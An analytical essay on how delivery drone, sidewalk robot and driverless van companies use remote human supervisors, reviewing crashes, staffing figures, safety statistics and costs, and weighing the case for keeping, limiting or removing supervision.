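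UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, chose ground-based radar to detect other aircraft. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) describes how the pilot's screen would work. A detected aircraft appears in blue, then turns white if it is heading for the alert area around the drone's route. Inside that area, it turns yellow, with a spoken "caution", if the software predicts that it will pass at a safe distance, and red, with a spoken "warning", if not. UPS defined a safe distance as 250 feet vertically or 2,000 feet horizontally.

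On a red alert, the pilot must give one of four commands: hold, reverse course, resume or make an emergency landing. In the four-function model described earlier, the radar system automates gathering and analysing information, while the pilot still makes the decision.

The exemption did not approve the radar itself, which needed a separate FAA evaluation before UPS could use it. The FAA also required a published notice to other pilots of each day's flying area and regular data on how well the system worked. UPS must report every intervention within 24 hours, including any unplanned hold or return to base. The FAA therefore collects the kind of figures outsiders would need to judge how much help delivery drones require.

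The Air Line Pilots Association and the National Agricultural Aviation Association opposed the approvals for Zipline and UPS, arguing that the companies had not shown that detection equipment was as safe as an observer. The FAA replied in the UPS case that people get tired and distracted, which fits Bainbridge's account of how poorly people watch for rare events. But the pilots' association pointed out that UPS had submitted its radar test results confidentially, so pilots who share the airspace could not examine them and had to rely on the FAA's assessment.

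The UTM software that keeps drones away from one another automated the coordination between companies' staff rather than the work of observers, who mainly looked for crewed aircraft.

### UPS's plan to move its pilots

UPS also planned to move its drone pilots from the delivery sites to a remote operations centre in Fisherville, Kentucky, where they would oversee flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. The drones already followed fixed routes that the crew could not alter, so their steering was already automated.

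Moving the pilots did not reduce the number of people needed. The table shows UPS's example of one route and then the staffing UPS initially expected with radar, which could vary by route.

| Arrangement | Pilot | People on site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on site, with observers | 1 | 2 observers | 3 |
| Pilot in Kentucky, with observers | 1 | 3 observers | 4 |
| Pilot in Kentucky, with radar | 1 | 2 ground crew | 3 |

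When the pilot left the site, somebody else had to go there to cover that end of the route. The radar then removed the need to watch the sky, but the remaining crew still had to inspect and load the aircraft. By these figures, UPS would automate one job, move another and need as many people as before. Savings would have to come later, from pilots who each handle several drones or ground crews who serve several routes, and UPS planned to start with one drone per pilot.

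The plan also created a supervisor position at the centre. The supervisor could oversee several pilots and would need a commercial pilot certificate, while the pilots needed only a drone certificate. FAA rules required the pilots' desks to be in the United States.

The connection matters more when the pilot is far from the drone. UPS planned a fibre line, a cable connection and a mobile network as backups for one another. If the control software failed, the pilot could switch to a backup control station. If the drone went outside safe limits, it would release a parachute without anyone having to intervene, but UPS has kept human intervention in the rest of the flight.

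### A pilot's job at Flytrex

At Flytrex, each pilot has more aircraft to watch. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October 2026 MIT Technology Review profile of one Flytrex pilot, Trevor Wischnewsky. He monitors drone deliveries from an operations centre rather than flying the aircraft himself. He uses data from GPS, lasers and other sensors, and steps in when something goes wrong. At his busiest, he watches up to ten drones.

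The job still requires flying knowledge. Flytrex asks for an FAA drone certificate and then gives pilots several weeks of FAA-approved training so that they are ready to take over a drone. The job resembles that of the flight coordinator in the FAA's proposed Part 108 rules, although a coordinator would not need a pilot certificate.

Weather is the most common hazard. In one case, the wind picked up seconds after a drone took off, and Wischnewsky brought it back safely. This shows how a person can help when a forecast or an automatic check misses a change. But the same gust may affect all ten drones at once, so the pilot would need a way to recall them as a group.

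Flytrex has automated the flying and given each pilot more vehicles, but a person can still intervene. A single anecdote doesn't show how often pilots need to intervene.

### From steering robots to helping them

Sidewalk-robot companies began with different amounts of human steering, and Coco had people pilot its robots from the start. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that other companies had spent years and billions of dollars on self-driving research without producing a large service. Coco would instead earn money from piloted robots and use their trips to train an autopilot meant to reduce the need for drivers.

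This stage lasted for years. Coco's robots were still remotely piloted when DoorDash began using them in Los Angeles and Chicago in April 2025, according to *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025). The pilots watched the camera feeds and took control at places such as busy intersections and construction zones.

In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) presented its new robot, Coco 2, as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". The robot can also use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 mph (Jones, 2026, *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). "Full autonomy" here means that software does the driving, but people may still watch the robots and be able to stop them. In an undated interview, a Coco executive said that "every autonomous vehicle company today has somebody watching" (discussed in Sacra's *Robots per Operator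 Drive Delivery Profitability*).

Coco wants each operator to handle more robots. A Coco Robotics recruitment page, *Empower cities, boost local economies, and delight customers with convenient delivery*, describes this as an increased "robot-to-pilot ratio". An executive spoke of wanting one operator to "manage multiple at a time", which suggests that this was not yet routine at the time of the interview.

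The same executives said the service is "not usable" if one of ten robots stalls and the other orders arrive five minutes late as a result, according to the interview quoted in Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*. Whether one stall delays the other orders depends on the form of control. If all ten robots need constant supervision, a five-minute rescue stops the other nine. If each robot calls for help only twice an hour, as in the earlier staffing example, the other nine will make between one and two calls in those five minutes, and the rest will drive on. Remote assistance therefore lets one person cover more robots than supervision does, provided that the robots can detect when they need help.

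Coco can transfer control of a robot to a person in under 300 milliseconds, during which a robot at 13 mph travels less than two metres. The person then needs time to respond. A controller who takes 20 seconds to open a call and understand the scene, as in the earlier street-crossing example, would take over after the robot had gone another 116 metres, so the robot has to slow down or stop by itself first.

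At other companies, remote workers did less of the steering from the start. By 2019, workers in Colombia guided Kiwibot's robots around Berkeley, California, by sending them points to drive to, and the robots handled the movement in between. Starship's robots drive themselves for most of a trip, with remote staff available for difficult places. Starship's fleet size doesn't show how many staff it uses, and estimates of it differ. Sacra's *Platform Scale Makes Robot Delivery Low-Margin* gives more than 2,000 robots in six countries, whereas King counted 1,200 in June 2026.

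Replacing a courier with a robot also creates work other than driving. In Sacra's *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Coco's executives said that a courier and a restaurant employee can resolve problems themselves. When a robot collects the order, the robot company has to deal with a missing drink or a locked door, and some of that work may go to the same remote staff.

### What Serve discloses

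As a listed company, Serve Robotics gives a fuller account of its controllers' work in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Remote supervisors monitor the fleet by video and help robots at some intersections or when they can't find a way through. If a robot is damaged or its battery is too low to get home, someone nearby fetches it.

In 2022, Serve introduced robots that could drive without continuous human oversight in certain places. The company says this lets one supervisor oversee several deliveries at once, at lower cost than its competitors' remotely driven robots. Serve has therefore automated most of the steering and assigned more robots to each supervisor, who can still intervene.

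The robots are also designed to override a supervisor's command and brake if the command would put them at risk of a collision. In its annual report, Serve argues that a robot that depends mainly on human oversight can't reach the highest level of safety, because people make mistakes. But the report also lists occasional human support for high-consequence safety decisions among Serve's design principles. These positions are compatible if software responds to split-second dangers and leaves unclear situations to people.

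btw.media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* finds that Serve discloses neither how often people help its robots nor how many robots each person oversees. The article does report a claimed completion rate of 99.8%, but a completed delivery may have needed help on the way. A fleet that completes 998 of 1,000 deliveries has this rate whether one delivery in 50 needed a minute of help, for a total of 20 minutes, or half of them did, for a total of more than eight hours.

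Serve's headcount gives only a rough idea of how many robots each supervisor covers. The company had 380 employees at the end of 2025, 49% of them (about 186) in operations. In the last quarter of that year, an average of 547 robots made deliveries each day, offering a combined 6,676 hours of service daily. If all 186 people worked 40 hours a week, there were about six robot-hours of service for every hour of operations work. Many of those employees presumably repair, charge or collect robots, so each supervisor probably covered more than six. The number could be lower if Serve also used contractors as supervisors.

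### Driverless vans

Chinese companies such as Neolix and Zelos make driverless vans with no cab, many of which carry parcels between depots and neighbourhood delivery stations. Someone could still drive these vans remotely. If the driver used to unload the parcels too, station staff now have to do it. The driver's work may therefore have been automated, moved to other people, or both.

Ratios of vans to remote controllers need to be interpreted as carefully as ratios for drones. Waymo has about 43 driverless taxis per remote assistant, but that figure counts parked and charging cars and leaves out roadside crews. A van on a fixed route between two depots may also need less help than a taxi, so the taxi figure doesn't predict the ratio for vans.

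### Software that ranks calls for help

All these companies still need people to answer calls, but software could decide which call comes first. A standard scheduling rule divides the cost of each minute a vehicle waits by the minutes of help it needs, then starts with the call that scores highest. The table applies this rule to three vehicles that call at the same moment, using illustrative costs.

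| Call | Cost of waiting, per minute | Help needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering drone needs a landing decision | $3.00 | 0.5 minutes | 6.0 |
| Robot with a meal waits at a barrier | $0.50 | 1 minute | 0.5 |
| Robot blocks a wheelchair ramp | $2.00 | 5 minutes | 0.4 |

The controller helps the drone first, then helps the robot at the barrier before the one on the ramp because the barrier call is short. The total cost of waiting is $3.25 in this order, compared with $3.75 if the ramp came second. However, this order leaves someone in a wheelchair stuck for an extra minute so that a meal can arrive sooner. If the company valued the blocked ramp at more than $2.50 a minute, the order would change.

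Ranking software therefore automates the choice of which call to answer, but people have to set the values it uses. The ranking rule also assumes that the harm from waiting grows steadily, so the software needs a separate rule for cases such as a robot on a rail crossing. The software also can't rank problems that no vehicle has reported, and these were the main source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

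Software can also decide which controller answers a robot's call. According to Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, Coco wants to reassign idle operators between robots, and even between countries. Suppose two cities each have one controller, who is busy 70% of the time with calls that average a minute but vary widely. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 140 seconds if each controller serves only one city, and 58 seconds if either can take calls from both.

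This benefit requires controllers who know both cities' streets and rules. In a mixed fleet, they would also have to be qualified to control both drones and robots. A robot operator without a pilot's training could not step in when a drone needs help, and the FAA's condition on UPS shows that drone pilots may have to work from within the country.

### A layered design for teams of aircraft

*GURU* proposes giving software much of the supervisor's role in directing a team of aircraft. The design has three layers. A slow planning layer chooses a general course of action and assigns roles to groups of aircraft. A faster action layer turns the plan into short movements, and a navigation layer carries them out and reports any deviation.

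A separate set of fixed rules checks the actions that the learned programs suggest, and the programs are not allowed to relax these rules. The rules can reject a plan if too few aircraft are working or if the aircraft can't communicate well enough, and they trigger a fallback manoeuvre when no permitted plan is left. People set the goals and limits, approve decisions with serious consequences and can override the system.

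The tests simulated a military setting with opposing teams and radio jamming, not parcel delivery. A trial counted as a success if at least half of one team's aircraft reached the target area. Early in training, the program never succeeded. By the end, it succeeded in about 46% of trials in new situations, and about 60% of the aircraft arrived. These rates don't predict how many parcels would arrive, because opponents were trying to stop the aircraft, but they are far below what a delivery company would need.

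A second experiment found a more important weakness. Further training raised the success rate from 56% to 70%, but the share of trials with a collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Collisions rose because the prototype penalized close passes between aircraft but did not forbid them. If the penalty is 10 points for a close pass and 15 for a late arrival, the program will choose the close pass. The design calls for fixed limits, which would rule out a close pass whatever the delay, but the prototype did not yet apply one to the distance between aircraft.

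The prototype also left out much of a supervisor's work. Each aircraft was given its course, such as approaching from the left, rather than getting it from the planning layer. The simulator could run 200 aircraft at once, but the reported results measure the aircraft's performance and the computer's speed, not whether one person could understand and correct the team. The experiment is evidence that software can coordinate movement under a given plan, but it provides little evidence that software can replace the person who decides whether the plan still makes sense.

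### Whether a delivery company uses an AI supervisor

No delivery company is publicly known to have replaced its human supervisors with AI. DoorDash's "AI dispatcher" assigns orders but is not responsible for vehicles in trouble. Serve's robots can override a dangerous command, but people still monitor the fleet. Flytrex began installing new docking equipment and "predictive AI" around Dallas in September 2026 (Peachey, 2026, *Flytrex deploys AI-powered drone delivery infrastructure in Dallas*), but the profile of its pilot from three weeks later still describes a person watching the drones.

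Coco 2's advertising comes closest to claiming that software has replaced the human supervisor, but driving a robot is a different task from supervising a fleet. An AI supervisor would have to detect that 50 robots had stopped for the same reason, decide whether to suspend the service and choose which vehicle a person should rescue first. To show that its software had replaced the human supervisor, a company would need to report shifts in which no person was watching and what happened when vehicles needed help.

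## The argument for removing the human supervisor

A delivery company could run shifts with nobody watching only if it, and in most places its regulator, accepted that the fleet no longer needs a supervisor. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Software controls delivery vehicles at least as safely as people do.
2. A supervisor who watches the software adds little safety.
3. Supervision costs enough to matter.
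4. A company can answer for harm even if nobody was supervising at the time.

The argument needs all four. Software might drive better than a person, for example, and still have fewer accidents when a person watches it.

In the milder form of removing the human supervisor, nobody watches the vehicles, but a remote assistant still responds when one requests help. In full removal, nobody can intervene.

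### Amazon's drone crashes

The best-documented delivery accidents involve Amazon's MK30 drone, which flies in a drone-only fleet. On October 1, 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, has published a factual account but no probable cause. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, gives these times:

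| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and sees no obstruction |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves |
| 9:49:03 | Its recorded data stop, about 150 feet from the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it, about 160 feet from the crane |

The ground crew had checked the route that morning, before the crane went up. They normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane raised at 8 a.m. could stand for hours before anyone looked again. The drones flew at about 200 feet, and the crane's operator estimated that the boom reached 197.

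Without a camera view or a warning from the building site, a supervisor would have had little chance of preventing the first collision. The second was easier to prevent because the second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended, which was enough time for a person to notice a missing aircraft and hold the next launch. NTSB Reports contains no account of what a remote pilot saw or did, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the pilot missed the loss or was still trying to understand it. A fixed rule that holds every launch on a route when a drone there stops transmitting could also have kept the second drone on the ground.

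Amazon paused its Arizona flights the next day and planned to resume them the day after, once it had finished its own review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). According to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, the review found no fault in the system, and Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions. If people carry out those inspections, Amazon responded to a failure of human checking by adding more of it.

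In both of the December 2024 test crashes in Oregon, the drone's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, mistook rain for the ground. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. Nobody could have acted in time to save the first drone, but an order to land might have saved the second, which fell four minutes later.

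Overhead cables have caused two more accidents. An MK30 clipped an internet cable as it took off in Waco, Texas, in 2025, and the NTSB chose not to investigate. On November 20, 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed after a delivery to a backyard near Detroit. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that the drone also struck a garage and became tangled in power lines. The FAA is investigating.

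A witness on the ground remembered thinking, before the Michigan accident, "It's going to come up under that wire" (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). A remote pilot with a good view might have thought the same, but would have needed to do so before the drone began to climb. If the cable was 5 metres above the drone and the drone climbed at 2 metres per second, it would have reached the cable in two and a half seconds. A thin cable may also be hard to see on video.

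### Collisions with sidewalk robots

Evidence about robots is weaker because it comes mostly from news reports, company statements and lawsuits. These accidents all involved robot-only fleets.

On October 26, 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a crosswalk against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine were injured. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), the bus company said the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. A controller watching the robot's video might therefore have seen the danger too.

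A remote assistant probably would not have prevented the accident, because nothing prompted the robot to call for help. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship blames night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. If so, the robot misread the light without detecting the error. Starship then routed all its robots away from the junction while it investigated. An advantage of software is that an operator can change the behaviour of a whole fleet within hours of one accident. The published accounts don't mention whether anyone was supervising the robot.

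An Arizona woman is suing Starship over a 2023 incident. She alleges that a robot knocked her down while she was working in a university parking garage (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026) and then drove into her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, 2026). If her account is right, someone watching the video could have stopped the robot after the first impact. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also describes a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue, alleging that a delivery robot hit him.

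Human controllers also cause accidents. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* describes another Tallinn crash, in which a person was driving a taxi remotely with a safety driver inside. The remote driver stopped at a red light and then drove on through the intersection, where the taxi and another vehicle collided. The taxi company said that its equipment had worked normally and blamed human error. The safety driver didn't prevent the crash. This is evidence against direct remote control, but weaker evidence against supervisors, who rarely steer.

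In several of these cases a person had a realistic chance to prevent harm, most clearly before the second drone left for the crane. But the cases can't show whether software is safer than people, because news reports leave out the accidents that supervisors prevented, and no company has published the number of deliveries over which these accidents occurred.

### How many deliveries would be enough

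A fleet with no accidents so far may simply have been lucky. The rule of three, a standard result in statistics, shows how long a clean record has to be. If the chance of an accident on each delivery is p, the chance of completing n deliveries without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a company needs enough deliveries to make such a lucky run no more than 5% likely:

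(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a company therefore needs about 300,000 deliveries without an accident. Thirty vehicles that each make three deliveries an hour, ten hours a day, would take 11 months. A single accident raises the requirement sharply:

| Accidents during the trial | Deliveries needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
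| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

Wing has made well over a million deliveries with remote pilots watching. Its record can show that supervised flights are safe, but it can't show what would happen without the pilots.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same and that accidents are independent. The Oregon crashes violated both assumptions because they followed a software update and happened four minutes apart. Strictly, a company would have to restart its count after any update that could affect safety. A mixed fleet would need a separate count for each vehicle type, and perhaps a third for handoffs.

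Comparing a supervised service with an unsupervised one takes far more data. Suppose supervised deliveries have one accident per 100,000 and removing the supervisor would double the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 2.4 million deliveries of each kind. The unsupervised deliveries would then cause about 24 extra accidents. If those accidents were serious, few regulators would allow the experiment.

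### Driverless taxis as a comparison

Driverless taxis provide the closest comparable large dataset. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance there, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

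An independent study also favours the cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. It found 68% fewer crashes of a kind that drivers would have to report to the police. The two sets of results differ a good deal by city:

| City | Waymo: change in injury crashes | IIHS: change in police-reportable crashes |
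|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% (small sample) |

Both studies find a clear overall benefit, but their numbers can differ because they cover different periods and count different events (the IIHS figures include minor crashes). San Francisco has the largest reduction in one column and a much smaller one in the other, which is a good reason not to quote a single percentage for the safety of driverless cars.

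This is the best support for the premise that software can control a vehicle at least as safely as a person, but it comes from taxis rather than delivery vehicles. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. A delivery drone may have to take off from a backyard where someone put up a cable last week. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined. Supporters can reply that delivery vehicles have an easier job in some ways, since a sidewalk robot moves slowly and carries no passengers. A good safety record is therefore plausible, but only delivery data can confirm it.

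Waymo's method would also miss some harm because it counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car. If the Tallinn bus had stopped just short of the robot, a count like this would leave out the passengers injured on board. It would also leave out the ambulance delayed by stalled taxis in San Francisco.

Waymo's cars have remote assistants, so their record doesn't show whether a fleet can operate safely without people. But the assistants mainly answer requests and don't watch every trip, which suggests that a fleet can have few crashes without constant supervision, provided that its vehicles request help when they need it.

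### Whether the supervisor adds safety

The best reason to think supervisors add little is that they can miss rare problems and may respond too late to sudden or widespread ones. A company may also neglect its automatic safeguards because it assumes a supervisor will catch whatever the safeguards miss.

However, a supervisor's successes are hard to count. When a Flytrex pilot called back a drone in rising wind, nothing crashed, so an accident database would not include the event. A fleet with excellent supervisors could therefore have the same accident record as one that never needed supervisors.

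Supervisors can also learn things that the vehicles can't detect. The crane operator in Arizona knew within moments that a drone had hit the boom. A phone call to someone who could stop launches could have saved the second drone. Software can't use such a warning unless the company has given people a way to send it.

Defenders of removal can reply that neither job requires someone to watch a map all day. An automatic hold could have stopped the second launch, and a staffed emergency line could have taken the crane operator's call. This reply is fairly convincing for both jobs, but it still relies on a person who can stop the fleet, so it supports only the milder version of removal.

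Companies could safely measure how many accidents supervisors prevent by keeping them in place and replaying their interventions in a simulator to see what the software would have done alone. Suppose supervisors intervene once in every 5,000 deliveries, or 60 times in 300,000. If six of the 60 replays ended in an accident, the unsupervised accident rate would be at least 1 in 50,000, twice the limit in the earlier example. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on the quality of the simulator. Replays would also miss accidents that supervisors cause by intervening when they shouldn't, so companies would need to review those separately.

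### What supervision costs

The cost of supervision per delivery is the controller's hourly cost divided by the number of deliveries that the controller's vehicles make in an hour. At $40 an hour and three deliveries per vehicle per hour:

cost per delivery = $40 ÷ (3 × vehicles per controller)

| Vehicles per controller | Cost per delivery | Saved by this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.33 | |
| 10 | $1.33 | $12.00 |
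| 30 | $0.44 | $0.89 |
| 100 | $0.13 | $0.31 |
| No controller | $0.00 | $0.13 |

A company that goes from one vehicle per controller to 100 gets 99% of the possible saving, and removing controllers entirely saves another 13 cents.

Amazon makes few drone deliveries now, but its goal is 500 million a year by 2030, according to Flying, and 13 cents per delivery would then come to $67 million a year. Small fleets have a stronger case for removal, because a rural service with two drones can't spread a controller's wages over 100 and would pay $6.67 per delivery. Such a company could instead share controllers with other towns, which would bring most of the saving without removing anyone.

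Three deliveries an hour is also optimistic for a sidewalk robot. At one an hour, supervision with 30 robots per controller costs $1.33 per delivery. This strengthens the case for removing the supervisor in slow or quiet services, but robots in those services tend to request help most often, so the company would still have to pay for assistants and field crews.

Whether supervision is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose an unsupervised fleet would have one accident per 100,000 deliveries, and a controller supervising 30 vehicles would prevent three in ten of those accidents. Supervising 100,000 deliveries costs about $44,000, so each prevented accident costs $148,000. That is worth paying if the typical accident injures a busload of passengers, but not if it damages a garage roof.

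Assigning more vehicles to each controller makes supervision cheaper, but it may not make preventing accidents much cheaper. With 100 vehicles per controller, the same supervision costs about $13,000. But if the controller has too many vehicles to watch and prevents only one accident in ten, each prevented accident still costs $133,000.

### Responsibility when nobody is watching

The European and proposed American drone rules described earlier let a company take on duties that would otherwise fall to a pilot, which partly settles who would be responsible. A company has more money than a controller and chooses the software and staffing, so making it pay could be fairer than blaming a person who had 30 vehicles to watch.

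Being responsible for an accident involves more than paying compensation. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the robot left before the police arrived. The bus company pointed out that leaving an accident without meeting one's legal obligations may be an offence. Starship said the robot's data showed that it had moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Whichever account is right, a robot can't help an injured person or answer a police officer's questions.

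A company could meet these duties without a live supervisor if it had to answer an emergency number within a set time, send someone to the scene and preserve the vehicle's recordings. Remote staff would still need some way to stop or move the vehicle after an accident, so this arrangement works less well if the company removes human supervision entirely.

A company that is liable for the harm its vehicles cause would still tend to remove its supervisors too early, because it would not pay for all of that harm. Some victims never claim, and nobody pays when a vehicle blocks a sidewalk or delays an ambulance. If the company did pay for all the harm, it would keep a supervisor whenever that cost less than the accidents the supervisor would prevent.

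### What the four premises leave out

The argument depends on accidents being separate events with a steady rate. An attacker who took over a fleet's control software could misuse every vehicle at once, and years of safe deliveries would be no evidence that such an attack was unlikely. A supervisor might notice drones flying somewhere odd but could do little if the stop command ran through the same hijacked system, so the command needs its own connection. However, each remote-control desk gives attackers another way into the system. Removing supervision entirely would close those routes, but some others would remain because the vehicles would still receive orders and updates.

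Faulty software can cause a similar problem without an attacker. In Chicago in 2026, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk after what the company called a deployment error. Several had changed route at the same time while leaving their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot may have behaved sensibly on its own, so that only someone looking at the group could see the problem. A passing runner noticed and filmed it. Engineers can now add a check for crowded robots, but they would have had to think of it beforehand to prevent this case.

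Removal is also hard to reverse. Training a controller takes weeks at Flytrex, for example, so a company that had dismissed its controllers could not replace them on the day its software failed. Over a few years, it might lose the people who knew how to train new ones. A company should count this against removal, even if it never needs controllers again.

Job losses follow the same curve as the savings. If Amazon reached 500 million deliveries a year, at three per vehicle per hour, its drones would work about 167 million hours. With controllers each working 2,000 hours a year, that would take 83,000 of them at one drone each, 2,800 at 30 and 830 at 100. Removing the last 830 would therefore eliminate far fewer jobs than raising the number of drones per controller, and probably fewer than replacing the couriers who would otherwise carry the parcels. Those 830 would, however, be the most experienced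 staff.

People who share the sidewalk and the airspace bear much of the risk, but a parking attendant or cyclist in a robot's way gets none of the 13 cents a customer may save. The Michigan crash renewed complaints about noise from drone flights over homes, according to IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026). A supervisor can't make a drone quieter, so some objections to these services are unrelated to supervision. But residents may reasonably want to be able to reach someone who can stop a vehicle.

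Cities could ask robot companies for payments and data in return. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that some are exploring both as ways to make sidewalks more accessible. Payments would spread the benefits more fairly, although they wouldn't make an unsafe robot acceptable. The data might be more useful than the payments if it included how often robots blocked people and for how long.

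### Keeping, limiting or removing supervision

Keeping a supervisor at all times is the easiest policy to explain and the safest choice for a new service. With one controller for every 30 vehicles, it costs about 44 cents per delivery. The danger is that a regulator may accept a name on a staffing list as proof that someone will notice a problem.

Removing the supervisor only under set conditions has a precedent in public transport. On June 24, 2026, robot buses on one line in Tampere, Finland, were due to start running without a safety driver on board, but with remote monitoring, according to the City of Tampere's *Driverless robot bus* (2026). The operator had tested the buses in traffic first. The city removed one human safeguard and kept another, on a short, fixed route. A restaurant fleet's destinations change with every order, so it would need stricter conditions. Reasonable ones might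 include:

- The company has enough supervised deliveries with the current software, on that type of route, and reports how often controllers had to prevent harm.
- Launches stop automatically if a vehicle disappears or several report the same fault.
- Someone is on call who can stop the fleet through a separate connection.
- Full supervision returns during storms and after any software update that affects safety.

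Suppose 90% of deliveries meet the conditions and have one on-call controller per 100 vehicles, while the other 10% keep one controller per 30. Supervision then costs an average of about 16 cents per delivery, down from 44. The company gets nearly two-thirds of the saving it would get from removing controllers entirely, and a person can still intervene.

Conditions could also apply to only one part of a trip. Both cable strikes happened as a drone took off after a delivery, so a controller might check only those takeoffs. If 30 drones each make three deliveries an hour, the controller has 90 takeoffs to check. At ten seconds each, the checks take 15 minutes an hour and cost 11 cents per delivery. Before requiring them, a regulator should test whether people can see cables in the video. For robots, the controller might check busy street crossings instead.

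An operator could relax supervision of a mixed fleet's drones before its robots, or the other way round. In the earlier staffing example, a controller spends 22 minutes of each hour on the weather, the airspace and 20 drones. If the drones no longer needed the controller, those 22 minutes would be enough to supervise 11 more robots. But somebody would still have to decide when the weather was too bad to fly, and a drone in a relay might still have to wait for a robot that had called for help.

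Removing the human supervisor entirely might suit places where a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a robot route inside a closed warehouse yard. The case is much weaker on public streets and over homes. A company that already has 100 vehicles per controller would save 13 cents per delivery by removing the controller, but it would lose its last way to stop a fleet that is doing something nobody planned for.
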